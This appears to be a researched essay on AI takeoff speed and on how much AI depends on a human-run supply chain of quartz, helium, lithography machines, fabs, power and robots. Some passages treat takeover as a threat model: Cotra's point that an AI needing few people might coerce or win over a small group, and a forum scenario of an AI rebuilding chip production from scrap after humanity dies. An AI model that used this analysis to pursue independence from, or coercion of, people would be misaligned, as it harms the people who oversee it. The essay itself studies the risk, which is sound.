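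AI does much better when the goal is clear. *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*, in The Indian Express, describes an August 2026 study in which automated researchers improved a model's behaviour on all ten benchmarks they worked on. Their best methods beat those proposed by experienced human researchers, on average within six hours, and the AI cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model after a fairly vague instruction. The same article says that in June 2026 Anthropic believed AI could not yet design its own successor without human help, although people were by then making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

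AI has automated a large part of the software loop, and the remaining part, inventing new methods, is hard to measure. AI may soon automate that too if invention is just a harder version of what these systems already do. If it is a different skill, the loop could continue for a while by improving known methods, then slow down when those improvements run out.

### How short the loop can get

When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *r* is 1.2, the doublings shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into four and a half years. Mathematicians call the point where a curve rises without limit a singularity, and Ord uses the term "singular growth" for growth that heads towards one. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite, but the calculation can suggest that growth must become almost instantaneous before it stops.

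Ord shows that this comes from treating improvement as continuous. In reality, an AI has to produce a better AI before the better one can start work, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, however large the gains are. For singular growth, the generation times have to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Rounds lasting 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would all be over within two years, but rounds lasting 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would go on forever, even though they also shrink towards zero.

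The example with *r* = 1.2 reaches this limit fairly soon. Its seventh doubling takes three months, about as long as developers now need to train a leading model. After that, training has to get shorter or each new model has to bring more than one doubling.

Feedback loops in AI development vary widely in length. According to Ord, AI can redesign a scaffold, the program that feeds a model its tasks and tools, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from data, takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip lithography could take decades. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

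Every physical step in a loop adds to the minimum time the loop takes. Training is one such step, because chips can do only so many operations a second. The hardware loops are much slower because they also depend on factories. Better AI might shorten the delay, but wafers still have to be processed and concrete still has to set.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives a formula for the effect of such a delay. The physicist-style quantity at its centre is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares how strongly gains in AI feed back into research with how quickly further research gets harder, and gains amplify themselves when it is above 1. For a reproduction number *R* and a delay *τ*, the fastest rate of amplification, even with unlimited research effort, is

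ln *R* ÷ *τ*

If *R* is 2, a gain can double at most once per delay. With the same strength of feedback, a software loop that takes six months could double it twice a year, while a loop that included three years of building a fab would double it once in three years.

Ord's result is evidence against a takeoff that lasts days, but not one that lasts a year. If each three-month round of improvement doubled an AI's capability, that capability would grow 16-fold in a year without any singularity. Ord expects growth to speed up while generation times are falling, then continue at a high but steady percentage rate, and finally level off. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year. The length of each round slows takeoff drastically only if the round has to include manufacturing new hardware.

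### Physical headroom

How far intelligence can grow on existing hardware depends on how much spare computing exists when AI reaches human level. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines this physical headroom as the computing that existing infrastructure can support, divided by the computing that AGI needs, when software reaches that level. The paper assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as AGI. This number and the paper's growth rate of 0.25 a year are illustrations, not estimates.

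It combines them with a scenario in which feedback is only just strong enough to amplify gains, and software takes about 12 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. With a headroom of 8, infrastructure causes no delay. With a headroom of 2, capacity runs short after AGI, which delays superintelligence. With a headroom of 0.75, there isn't enough capacity for AGI when the software is ready, so both AGI and superintelligence arrive later.

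A short calculation shows where these results come from. If *Q* is the increase in computing that superintelligence needs, *F* the headroom and *g* the growth rate, capacity is sufficient after

ln(*Q* ÷ *F*) ÷ *g*

years. That gives about 10 years for a headroom of 8, which is less than the 12 that the software takes anyway. For a headroom of 2 it gives about 16 years, and for 0.75 about 20.

Human-run industry is increasing computing capacity much faster than the paper assumes. At the rate Epoch AI found, 2.6-fold a year, a headroom of 2 would be enough after about four years, and the slow scenario would involve no wait. But in the paper's fastest scenario, software gets from AGI to superintelligence in less than six months, and AI would need a headroom of about 65 to avoid waiting for hardware, even at that growth rate. Physical limits therefore matter most when software is improving fastest,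 which is the case that people who worry about a sudden takeoff have in mind.

The paper's assumption that superintelligence needs 100 times the computing, even after any savings from better algorithms, is weak. The software loop is supposed to produce those savings. If AI researchers cut the computing that a given ability requires by a factor of 100 during takeoff, the net increase is zero and computing never limits progress. The model can be used to estimate how long a shortage would last, but not whether one will occur.

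Headroom also depends on whether the chips are used to run models or to train them. Companies that have trained a human-level AI will have enough hardware to run a very large number of copies, so there is likely to be plenty of room for more AI labour. There is less room to train a much larger model, because a company that has just used most of its chips to train one model can't do a training run 100 times the size.

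### Practice in the world

A separate argument that software alone won't produce superintelligence concerns training data rather than chips. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that skill in everything else would quickly follow. AI systems, like people, get good at what they practise. They could practise programming extensively because the internet contains an enormous amount of actual code. For most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice, which teach a model much less than examples of the work itself would.

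The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. An AI confined to a data centre could improve only against tests that it or its makers had devised, so it might get better at the tests without getting better at the job. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark. Similarly, the alignment method that worked well on small models had no effect in production.

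The usual reply is that future AI will need far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than the self-driving company Waymo needed for its cars. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson argues that automated researchers will probably find learning methods this efficient quite quickly, since the human brain proves they exist. An AI that could pick up law, video games and drug discovery in simulation would have learned how to learn, and might then need only a little real experience to do physical work.

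Reed replies that efficient learning doesn't help where there are no data, and that for many tasks the data don't exist until someone tries. A company can't use a simulation to find out what its customers will want, because the customers haven't decided yet. Reed also doubts that researchers in a data centre could recognise a better learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on.

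The teenager example strongly supports Davidson's side, but it also supports Reed's point, because those 20 hours take place on a road. The two sides disagree mainly about how much experience an AI needs. If it needs a few hours of practice per skill, the delay is trivial, because it can get them soon after it leaves the data centre and one copy can share what it learns with all the others. If it needs thousands of hours supervised by human experts, the delay could be years. A shortage of experts already affects the software loop to some extent. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on human expertise and that there are only so many top specialists to hire.

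How much the argument slows takeoff also depends on what counts as the end of takeoff. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all domains, and Reed gives good reasons to expect some domains to lag. But an AI that was vastly better than people at mathematics, programming and AI research, and only average at running a company, would already have changed a great deal.

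AI can get practice by working for people, so the need for practice doesn't make physical independence a requirement either. Reed expects the practice to come from deployment throughout the economy, which makes AI more dependent on human cooperation during takeoff. The need for practice would, however, make independence harder to achieve later, because running a chip factory is one of the skills that nobody has fully written down. Transformer asked Reed about a scenario in which every TSMC employee wears a camera and explains their job to an AI. Reed thought that it would take months to collect enough recordings even to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that such delays could add several years.

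## What the AI supply chain requires

Chipmaking is only one stage in the supply chain that keeps an AI running. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, a 2026 atlas, maps the chain across 109 stages in 15 countries, from quartz mines to chatbots. At 32 of these stages, one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. The atlas doesn't count workers, but it gives a good idea of how many industries machines would have to run before AI could do without people.

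### Minerals and wafers

The chain begins with quartz. The rarest quartz is used for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon, which they then draw out as ingots and slice into wafers. The crucibles must be extremely pure, or they contaminate the silicon. According to *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic*, an article by the commodities consultancy CRU, only two companies can make the best grade of quartz economically and at scale. Both operate in Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Workers there mine the rock, crush, wash and sort it, then purify it with chemicals and heat.

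Hurricane Helene stopped quartz production at Spruce Pine in September 2024. Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* describes how the two companies there immediately began restarting their plants. Sibelco was shipping quartz again by 10 October, though not yet at full capacity. An AI that depended on these plants would need machines that could restore them after a flood as well as run them.

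An AI might not need quartz from Spruce Pine. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026) notes that manufacturers could use cultured quartz, which grows in a factory, but rarely do because it is expensive. It costs about $200 a kilogram, roughly 17 times as much as the most expensive mined grade. China announced large quartz deposits in April 2025, but initial tests found at least twice the impurities of the best Spruce Pine quartz. Spruce Pine's monopoly survives because the alternatives cost more, so it constrains a determined AI much less than a monopoly with no alternatives would.

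Other minerals tie chipmaking to seemingly unrelated industries. Gallium is used in laser diodes and some of the circuits in high-performance computers, and China produces 99% of the world's primary supply (Schnebele, 2026, *Gallium*). Producers recover most of it while processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. At that concentration, a kilogram of gallium takes at least 20 tonnes of ore, so a machine industry that used gallium would need something like an aluminium industry too. Globaia traces similar links to Ukrainian steel mills, which supplied neon for chipmaking lasers, and to Brazilian sugarcane, the raw material for a film inside Nvidia's chips.

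China was the leading producer of 39 mineral commodities in 2023, according to USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026), but its share of the world's reserves was relatively small. Its lead therefore depends more on where people have built mines and refineries than on where the ore is. An AI could mine ore elsewhere, but it would have to build the refineries first.

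### Lithography and chip factories

The most advanced lithography machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which they produce by vaporising 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Only ASML makes these machines, using mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf. Four other companies sell most of a fab's other equipment. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites an OECD warning that overall market shares can understate this kind of dependence. A part with no substitute may account for only a tiny fraction of the industry's spending.

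In 2025 ASML had more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, and it sold 535 systems, according to its *Strategic report*. That is one system for every 82 employees, not counting suppliers' staff. The company worked for almost ten years on its newest EUV machine before delivering one that met the full specification. Its order backlog equals about 14 months of sales.

People also have to maintain the machines after delivery. ASML's engineers do this in customers' fabs, and ASML's *Annual Report 2025* says they now use AI to help with diagnosis, which makes preventive maintenance more efficient. People still have to replace the worn parts that the software helps find.

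Inside a modern fab, overhead rails carry wafers from machine to machine in sealed pods. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee guesses that machines already do most of the routine work in fabs, and that people remain because equipment sometimes breaks down, including at night, and fixing it takes very specific knowledge. Lee admits to not knowing the industry well, and Cotra says somebody should find out how automated TSMC is. If Lee is right, a fab could need almost no human help while its equipment works and still stop soon after people left.

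A fab also needs a constant supply of materials. Globaia puts its water use at 10 million gallons a day, purified to parts per quadrillion. Fabs use helium to carry heat away from the wafers, among other purposes. Business Today's *China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain* reports that making the most advanced processors takes more than 30 steps that use helium. The United States and Qatar supplied about three quarters of the world's helium in 2025. Taiwan's chipmakers got nearly 88% of theirs from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026).

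In 2026, military strikes damaged Qatar's helium plants and war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf. In November, about 30% of the world's helium supply was still cut off, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). China had also temporarily banned helium exports. No affordable gas can replace helium; neon would work but might cost 10,000 times as much.

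Chipmaking survived this fairly severe test of a chokepoint. A chemist interviewed by Marketplace had not heard of any company shutting its plants. SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, had said early in the year that it had several sources of helium and enough in stock. Losing a dominant supplier evidently does not have to stop the supply chain within months. But chipmakers still had other suppliers, while a population of AIs on its own would have to find, purify and ship the gas itself.

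Packaging then joins the finished processors to stacks of fast memory. TSMC is central to advanced packaging, and a few Korean and American companies make the memory. Demand for both exceeds capacity, with backlogs that Globaia measures in years.

### Buildings, power and repair

Technicians fit the packaged chips into servers, mount the servers in racks and connect the cables. Constructing the buildings also takes a lot of labour. The 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has a workforce of over 5,000 people, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the economics of data centres. At the same ratio, building 100 gigawatts all at once would take about 420,000. According to the essay, building at a larger scale should be more efficient, but labour might still become the most acute shortage because nobody can yet mass-produce workers.

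Companies can solve some of the other shortages by spending more. Power generation makes up only about 7% of a data centre's cost, so a company in a hurry can afford to pay double for it. Companies can also change their cooling systems. In 2024 a Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre because the environmental assessment left out the effect of climate change on the local aquifer. Google then announced a new proposal with air cooling, as Marciniak recounts in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

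The electricity grid is harder to change quickly because high-voltage lines need permits, land, equipment and lengthy construction. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so Marciniak expects local bottlenecks sooner than a global shortage. In parts of West London, where data centres had taken up much of the spare capacity, some housing developers learned they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. Ireland now requires new data centres to provide enough generation or storage to match their maximum demand. This makes them less dependent on the grid but more dependent on suppliers of turbines, fuel and batteries.

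Ships, lorries and cables connect all these stages. Undersea cables carry about 99% of international internet traffic. On land, as Lee points out, people climb telephone poles to replace optical fibre and go through crawl spaces to connect it. These jobs are spread over many sites, like the last 1% of the work at a remote mine.

### How many people it takes

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. When she put this figure to Lee, he replied only "Yeah." Lee had earlier suggested tens of millions for a future society in which AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do the physical work. Shortly afterwards, though, he said he didn't know whether the number would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

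The estimate is plausible, but it is only a guess. ASML, which makes lithography machines, has 5,100 suppliers. If each had just 50 people working on ASML's orders, that would be 255,000 workers, nearly six times the company's own staff, for one type of equipment. Even so, tens of millions of workers would be at most about 1% of humanity.

The number of workers AI needs also depends on how we count them. Suppose a copper mine employs 1,000 people and sells 1% of its copper to companies building data centres. In proportion to sales, ten of those workers support AI. But if the mine needs at least 600 people to produce any copper, AI depends on all 600, unless another mine can take over. The miners need food, housing and medical care, so a full count would also include some farmers, builders and doctors. Replacing the miners with robots would remove the need for both the miners and the people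 who support them, but the robots would need their own factories and repair shops.

Cotra wants somebody to map the whole AI supply chain, including how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain a population of millions of AIs, and how many people could die without affecting them. Regular updates would show how fast the dependence was shrinking. She thinks whether AI needs a million people or a thousand matters a great deal for takeover risk, because an AI that needed only a thousand might get by with a small group it had coerced or won over.

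A falling headcount could still be misleading if the last few people were the ones with skills that nobody else had.

### Closure

Closure is the engineering term for the share of its own parts, materials, energy and know-how that a production system can supply. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. His design had three main parts: a constructor that could build any machine from a description, a copier that could duplicate descriptions, and a controller that operated the other two.

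To reproduce, the machine starts with a description of its own constructor, copier and controller. The constructor builds a second set from the description. The copier then duplicates the description without interpreting it, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can now also reproduce. Copying the description separately avoids an infinite regress, in which each description would have to contain a description of itself.

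Von Neumann's first version of a self-reproducing machine picked its parts from a store of ready-made components. He acknowledged that this left out half the problem, and perhaps the more important half, because it didn't explain where the components came from. An AI that can copy its own files is in a similar position, because it can only copy them onto chips that somebody else has made.

A NASA summer study took up the missing half in 1980. It sketched a factory that would land on the Moon as a "seed" of about 100 tonnes, mine the soil and build more factories like itself. The study distinguished three kinds of closure:

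- **Matter:** the factory can obtain every material and make every part it needs.
- **Energy:** it can generate enough power to run and to build its own power supply.
- **Information:** it has all the designs, instructions and control software needed for the work.

As with replacement chips, being able to make a part is not enough if it wears out faster than the factory can replace it.

An AI population that ran the AI supply chain would face the same conditions. Solar panels might give it closure of energy for a while, but it would eventually have to make new ones. Closure of information would be incomplete if workers took tacit knowledge with them when they left. Closure of matter would be the largest task, because it includes the quartz, the gallium, the helium and every machine that processes them.

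Earlier work on space manufacturing, cited in the NASA study, estimated that a system could achieve 90–96% closure of matter. The remaining "vitamin parts" would come from Earth and included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. A factory that makes all its own steel but none of its own chips could have closure of well over 99% by weight and still be unable to build a working copy of itself.

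Suppose a lunar factory weighs 100 tonnes and makes 95 tonnes of each copy itself. The other five tonnes have to come from Earth. If rockets bring 50 tonnes a year, the Moon gains at most ten factories a year, whether it already has ten or ten thousand. With imports of *I* tonnes a year and closure *c*, the most that industry can add in a year is

*I* ÷ (1 − *c*)

Raising closure from 95% to 99% increases the limit from 1,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year, but the limit is still fixed. The factories can't keep growing at a steady percentage rate unless imports grow with them or closure becomes complete. A small group of human specialists who make the last few parts could similarly limit how fast a whole industry of machines grows.

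In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, a more recent paper on space industry, Potapov (2026) also expects closure to come late. The paper describes a machine civilisation that gets its bulk materials locally, perhaps on Mars, but for a long time imports high-precision components, specialised tools and replacement parts from Earth. These imports would almost certainly include chips. Potapov argues that Mars plausibly has the necessary elements, so the difficulty lies in robotics, manufacturing and organisation. Given much better robots and planning, Potapov considers the project nearly achievable over several decades to a century. The paper gives no parts list or schedule to support this judgement of plausibility.

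*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) gives a similarly long estimate of possibly more than a century for AI to become self-sustaining at the technology level of the time, though human help could shorten this considerably. The paper lists 21 technologies an AI would need to sustain itself, including self-repair, spare parts and the management of semiconductor factories. The list is useful, but the estimate is weak evidence because it relies on several chatbots' ratings of each technology's difficulty on a five-point scale.

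No company or country is close to self-sufficient in advanced chips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes the current relationship as asymmetric interdependence. China has enormous capacity but faces export controls on advanced equipment. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States can match China's scale only in a coalition. The only system known to make advanced chips without outside help is the entire world economy, including its human workers.

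### Running without new chips

A population of AIs that lacked closure would not shut down at once. Suppose it could no longer get new chips but could keep its power and cooling going. If a chip is equally likely to fail in any year, whatever its age, and lasts *L* years on average, the number still working after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × e^(−*t*/*L*)

where *N*₀ is the number at the start. The table shows what would remain of 10 million chips.

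| Years without new chips | Average life of 6 years | Average life of 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 million | 8.5 million |
| 10 | 1.9 million | 7.2 million |
| 20 | 360,000 | 5.1 million |
| 30 | 67,000 | 3.7 million |

A chip lifespan of six years is close to the period over which large cloud companies have written off the cost of their servers. It is probably too pessimistic for an AI that cannot get replacements. Marciniak points out that AI chips lose value quickly partly because more efficient ones replace them, and a chip that is no longer worth its electricity may still work. The more optimistic figure of thirty years is based on reports that graphics chips can last for decades with good care.

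The chip is not the only part that can fail. Suppose it lasts 30 years on average, but its power supply and cooling pump each last ten. If nobody can replace any of them, the failure rates add up:

1/30 + 1/10 + 1/10 = 7/30

The unit then lasts just over four years on average. Robots that could swap power supplies and pumps would bring this back towards 30 years for as long as the spare parts lasted, even if the robots could not make chips.

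More efficient software could keep the AIs running for longer as chips fail. If chips last six years on average, half of them fail every 4.2 years. If the AIs doubled their software's efficiency in that time, they could run the same number of copies on half the hardware. Efficiency has recently improved much faster than that. A takeoff lasting a year or two could therefore be over before chip failures made much difference, though a power cut would be a much more urgent problem.

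### Salvage and simpler chips

The forum debate over how little equipment an AI would need to start again is largely about what it could do in that time. One participant imagined that everyone on Earth died at once, leaving an AI as clever as von Neumann on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots it controls remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels and build more robots from scrap, and each added chip runs another copy of the AI. Ordinary houses contain usable chips, and large data centres hold many more. The robots needn't be very good, since students have built fingerless ones for about $20,000 that can cook a meal under remote control.

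A critic expected the project to fail early, mainly because the power grid would collapse. The critic thought that unless AIs had automated the economy beforehand, they would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, because they would have little computing power and people had already used up the most accessible resources.

The first participant pointed out that the solar panel was there so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid fails, but a good electrical engineer could get around this with car batteries and other common parts. The critic, who had overlooked the panel, conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild the supply chain, though slowly and with great difficulty.

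This would provide electricity for the first few decades, since solar panels often last 25 to 30 years, but two robots still might not be enough. Another doubter in the forum suspected that robots made from scrap would be less precise than the ones that built them, so each generation would do worse work while the original robots wore out. Starting with a thousand factory-made robots would reduce the risk of an early accident ending the project. The AI also needs enough computing power to control the robots. If each robot needs only about as much as a self-driving car, salvaged chips could run many of them, but if each needs thousands of the best chips, the project could stall before it produced any new chips.

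The AI would eventually have to make chips. The first participant argued that it could do this with a much simpler supply chain than ours, because people designed ours to keep costs down. Electron-beam lithography, for example, draws circuits directly with a beam of electrons. It can produce finer detail than EUV light, and the machines are far easier to build, but they are very slow. An AI with plenty of time and no alternative might fill square kilometres of warehouses with millions of these machines, which no human company would do.

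Printing chips with electron beams instead of EUV light would probably be much slower. One of ASML's leading EUV machines can process 230 wafers an hour. If an electron-beam machine took a week to print one layer on one wafer, it would take roughly 39,000 electron-beam machines to match a single EUV machine.

But the AI wouldn't have to match it. If each wafer needs 50 printed layers and holds 60 large chips, a thousand of these slow machines could make about 60,000 chips a year, assuming none were faulty. If chips last six years on average, that output would keep about 360,000 running indefinitely, the same number the table shows after 20 years with no new chips. That could sustain an AI population, though a tiny one compared with what today's fabs could support.

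With electron beams, the AI would no longer need EUV machines, but it would still need pure silicon, chemicals, vacuum pumps and the other equipment in a fab. Using older chip designs would make some of those inputs easier to supply. Business Today quotes an estimate that helium use has risen from 8–10 litres per wafer for the 45-nanometre generation of chips, which went on sale in the late 2000s, to about 240 litres for the 2-nanometre generation. But older chips do less work per unit of electricity, so the AI would need more panels to do the same amount of thinking.

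The salvage argument therefore makes survival without people look more feasible than the size of today's supply chain suggests, but salvage would be a poor route to rapid growth. As the critic emphasised, an AI that took over by wrecking civilisation would lose the trade and industry that supplied it with new chips. It would have to spend years, perhaps decades, recovering capacity that human workers had been expanding every year.

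## Whether machines can take over the remaining human tasks

An AI would not have to rebuild industry from scrap if people had already handed their jobs over to robots. In a June 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra expects this handover to happen decades sooner than Lee does. They agree that companies already make thousands of humanoid robots and that these robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the robots' software. Lee thinks the hardware also falls well short, because the robots have clumsy hands and break down too often.

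How long the handover would take depends partly on whether robots need better minds or better bodies. A better mind is software, so developers could install it on every robot already built. A better body would require engineers to design and test new parts, and factories to make them for each robot.

### Minds and bodies

If a skilled person can do a job by controlling a machine, then the machine's hardware is good enough, and any failure to do the job without the person comes from its control software. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses such evidence to argue that hardware is not the bottleneck. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Each machine needed an operator, so it was worth using only where a person couldn't be present.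 AI that could replace the operator would remove that restriction. Binder thinks any AI able to do every job that can be done remotely on a computer could also operate these machines, since jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction.

Today's humanoids do much worse on the same test. A Reuters investigation, published by SigmaLive as *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*, describes a training centre in the Chinese city of Liuzhou where people wearing headsets guide humanoids through tasks such as sorting crates. A novice trainer may get one usable movement in 300 attempts, and an experienced one gets one in 50. The cause may be the robot's body or its link to the trainer, who sees what the robot sees but feels little or nothing of what it touches. It can't be bad AI, because a person is controlling the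 robot. Binder's examples show that some machines can do skilled work under good control, but they don't show that the humanoids now in production can.

### Hands and touch

Lee's doubts about hands come partly from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies have sold robots to homes and factories for decades. According to research Brooks cites in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin. In one experiment, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers anaesthetised her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

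Brooks argues that robots can't learn this kind of skill the way AI learned language. Speech recognition and image labelling succeeded because engineers had already worked out how to record sound and pictures and keep the parts that matter. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. The robot makers Figure and Tesla train their humanoids on video of people working, which doesn't capture the forces involved. In September 2025 Brooks concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called it "a few-years-away problem" that March.

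Shortly before Brooks's essay appeared, his colleague Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, which turned out to be a good test of the essay's argument. Holson expected the hardest to take a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within about three months. Its robots used a key and spread peanut butter with simple grippers and no force sensors. Wrist cameras showed how the rubber fingers and the objects bent, which was enough for the AI to judge the force.

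Physical Intelligence's own account, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), gives an average success rate of 52%, with less than nine hours of training data for most tasks. When the company trained a standard AI model that had no earlier experience of controlling robots, the success rate was zero. Better software explains this difference, which supports Cotra. But hardware also mattered. The company couldn't do two of the five hardest challenges as set, because its gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

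These results weaken the claim that machines need a sense of touch to be dexterous. They are less encouraging about work that a camera can't see, which includes much repair work and Brooks's example of finding an object inside a bag by feel.

Brooks and Binder also disagree less than they seem to. Brooks argues against the idea of a humanoid that can step into any manual job without changes to the workplace. Binder doesn't need such a robot, because people designed today's workplaces for human hands, and machines could work in different ones. A robot arm with a drill mounted on it doesn't need to grip a handle. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Brooks expects plenty of robots in fifteen years, many with wheels and two-fingered grippers. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if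 the machines they operated had bigger knobs.

Redesigning workplaces for robots is easiest in a new factory. Existing power lines, mines and crawl spaces would need either robots that fit them or people to rebuild them first. Redesign therefore replaces part of a difficult research problem with a large construction job.

### What robots could do in late 2026

Robots already do some of the work in the AI supply chain. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) report that thousands of self-driving trucks haul material at mines with very little human oversight. Warehouse robots pick thousands of kinds of items with over 99% reliability. The battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug flexible cables into battery packs. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reports that robots also install memory cards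 in servers at a factory in Shanghai. China's State Grid plans to spend $1 billion on robots to inspect substations and maintain power lines and equipment.

These robots lack transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without much retraining, which Rivière and Denain identify as the main bottleneck. They found no robot that had attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, where space is tight and it is hard to see. Transfer is improving, though. In September 2026 Figure tested its robots on household tasks in 30 homes they had never seen. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour.

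Humanoid robots in factory trials still do a narrow range of work. A Figure humanoid loaded 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over 11 months, but it repeated a single operation and people dealt with anything unusual, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. No company has yet published evidence that humanoids on an assembly line pay for themselves. At a wheel-bearing factory, humanoids take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* adds that humanoids are not expected to take over wiring, welding or painting in car plants for at least eight years.

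Longer hours make up for only part of this slowness. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but robots can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot working at a third of human speed does as much as a person does in 6.7 hours, a little less than a normal shift, and one working at a tenth of human speed does two hours' worth. Most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, so they need spare batteries to work that long.

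Lee says a rapid increase in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest that his forecast is too pessimistic. Shipments nearly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, but the way these robots are used makes the increase weak evidence that they could replace miners. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13%, and warehouses and logistics 5%. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and other services, according to Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas*.

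Some manufacturers expect to move much faster. Samsung, which makes memory chips as well as phones, aims to automate its factories fully or almost fully by 2030, with humanoid robots on the assembly lines and AI doing the supervisors' jobs, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). Factories that were only almost fully automated would still depend on some human workers.

### Reliability and repair

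Lee has seen two promising kinds of robot spread slowly. One is Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that travels at four miles an hour. About six years before the debate, Lee watched one deliver lunches at George Mason University. The robots worked well, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but most places still have no delivery robots. Lee isn't sure why but suspects a mixture of breakdowns, repair costs and thin profits.

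Waymo's driverless cars are the more worrying precedent, because the market for taxis is large. Holson points out that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009 but didn't sell Holson a ride until 2024. Lee says that ten years ago its software already handled about 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

That improvement means 100 times fewer errors. The humanoids in the bearing factory succeed more than 98% of the time, which is good for a robot. At about 96 parts an hour, a 2% failure rate would still mean nearly two failures every hour. If a person has to sort out each one, the factory can't run overnight without staff.

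Robots also wear out. Lee describes a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn down, and says it would not be economically viable. That depends on the cost of the repair. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. It does about $5,000 worth of work a week, so a $500 weekly repair would be tolerable. But a staff member at the Liuzhou centre said its robots work at a fifth of human speed, and at that pace a week's work is worth only about $1,000.

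Without people, robots have to do the repairs as well. If a robot breaks down after *W* days of work and other robots spend *R* days fixing it, repairs take up this share of all robot labour:

*R* ÷ *W*

If each robot works for seven days before breaking down and takes one day of robot labour to fix, repairs use a seventh of the fleet's labour. If a human technician could do the repair in a day but robots are five times slower, the share rises to five sevenths. If the technician would need a day and a half, the robots would need 7.5 days, which is more work than each robot provides before it breaks down, so the fleet couldn't keep itself running even if it did nothing else. Slowness and fragility therefore make each other's effects worse. The problem could also shrink quickly, because doubling both the robots' speed and their working life would cut the share to a quarter of its previous level.

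Lee compares the human body, which can work for decades and heal its own cuts, to a bird. We can build aeroplanes, but nothing as efficient as a bird that can also land on a branch. But an industry doesn't need robots that heal if it can make and fit spare parts cheaply enough.

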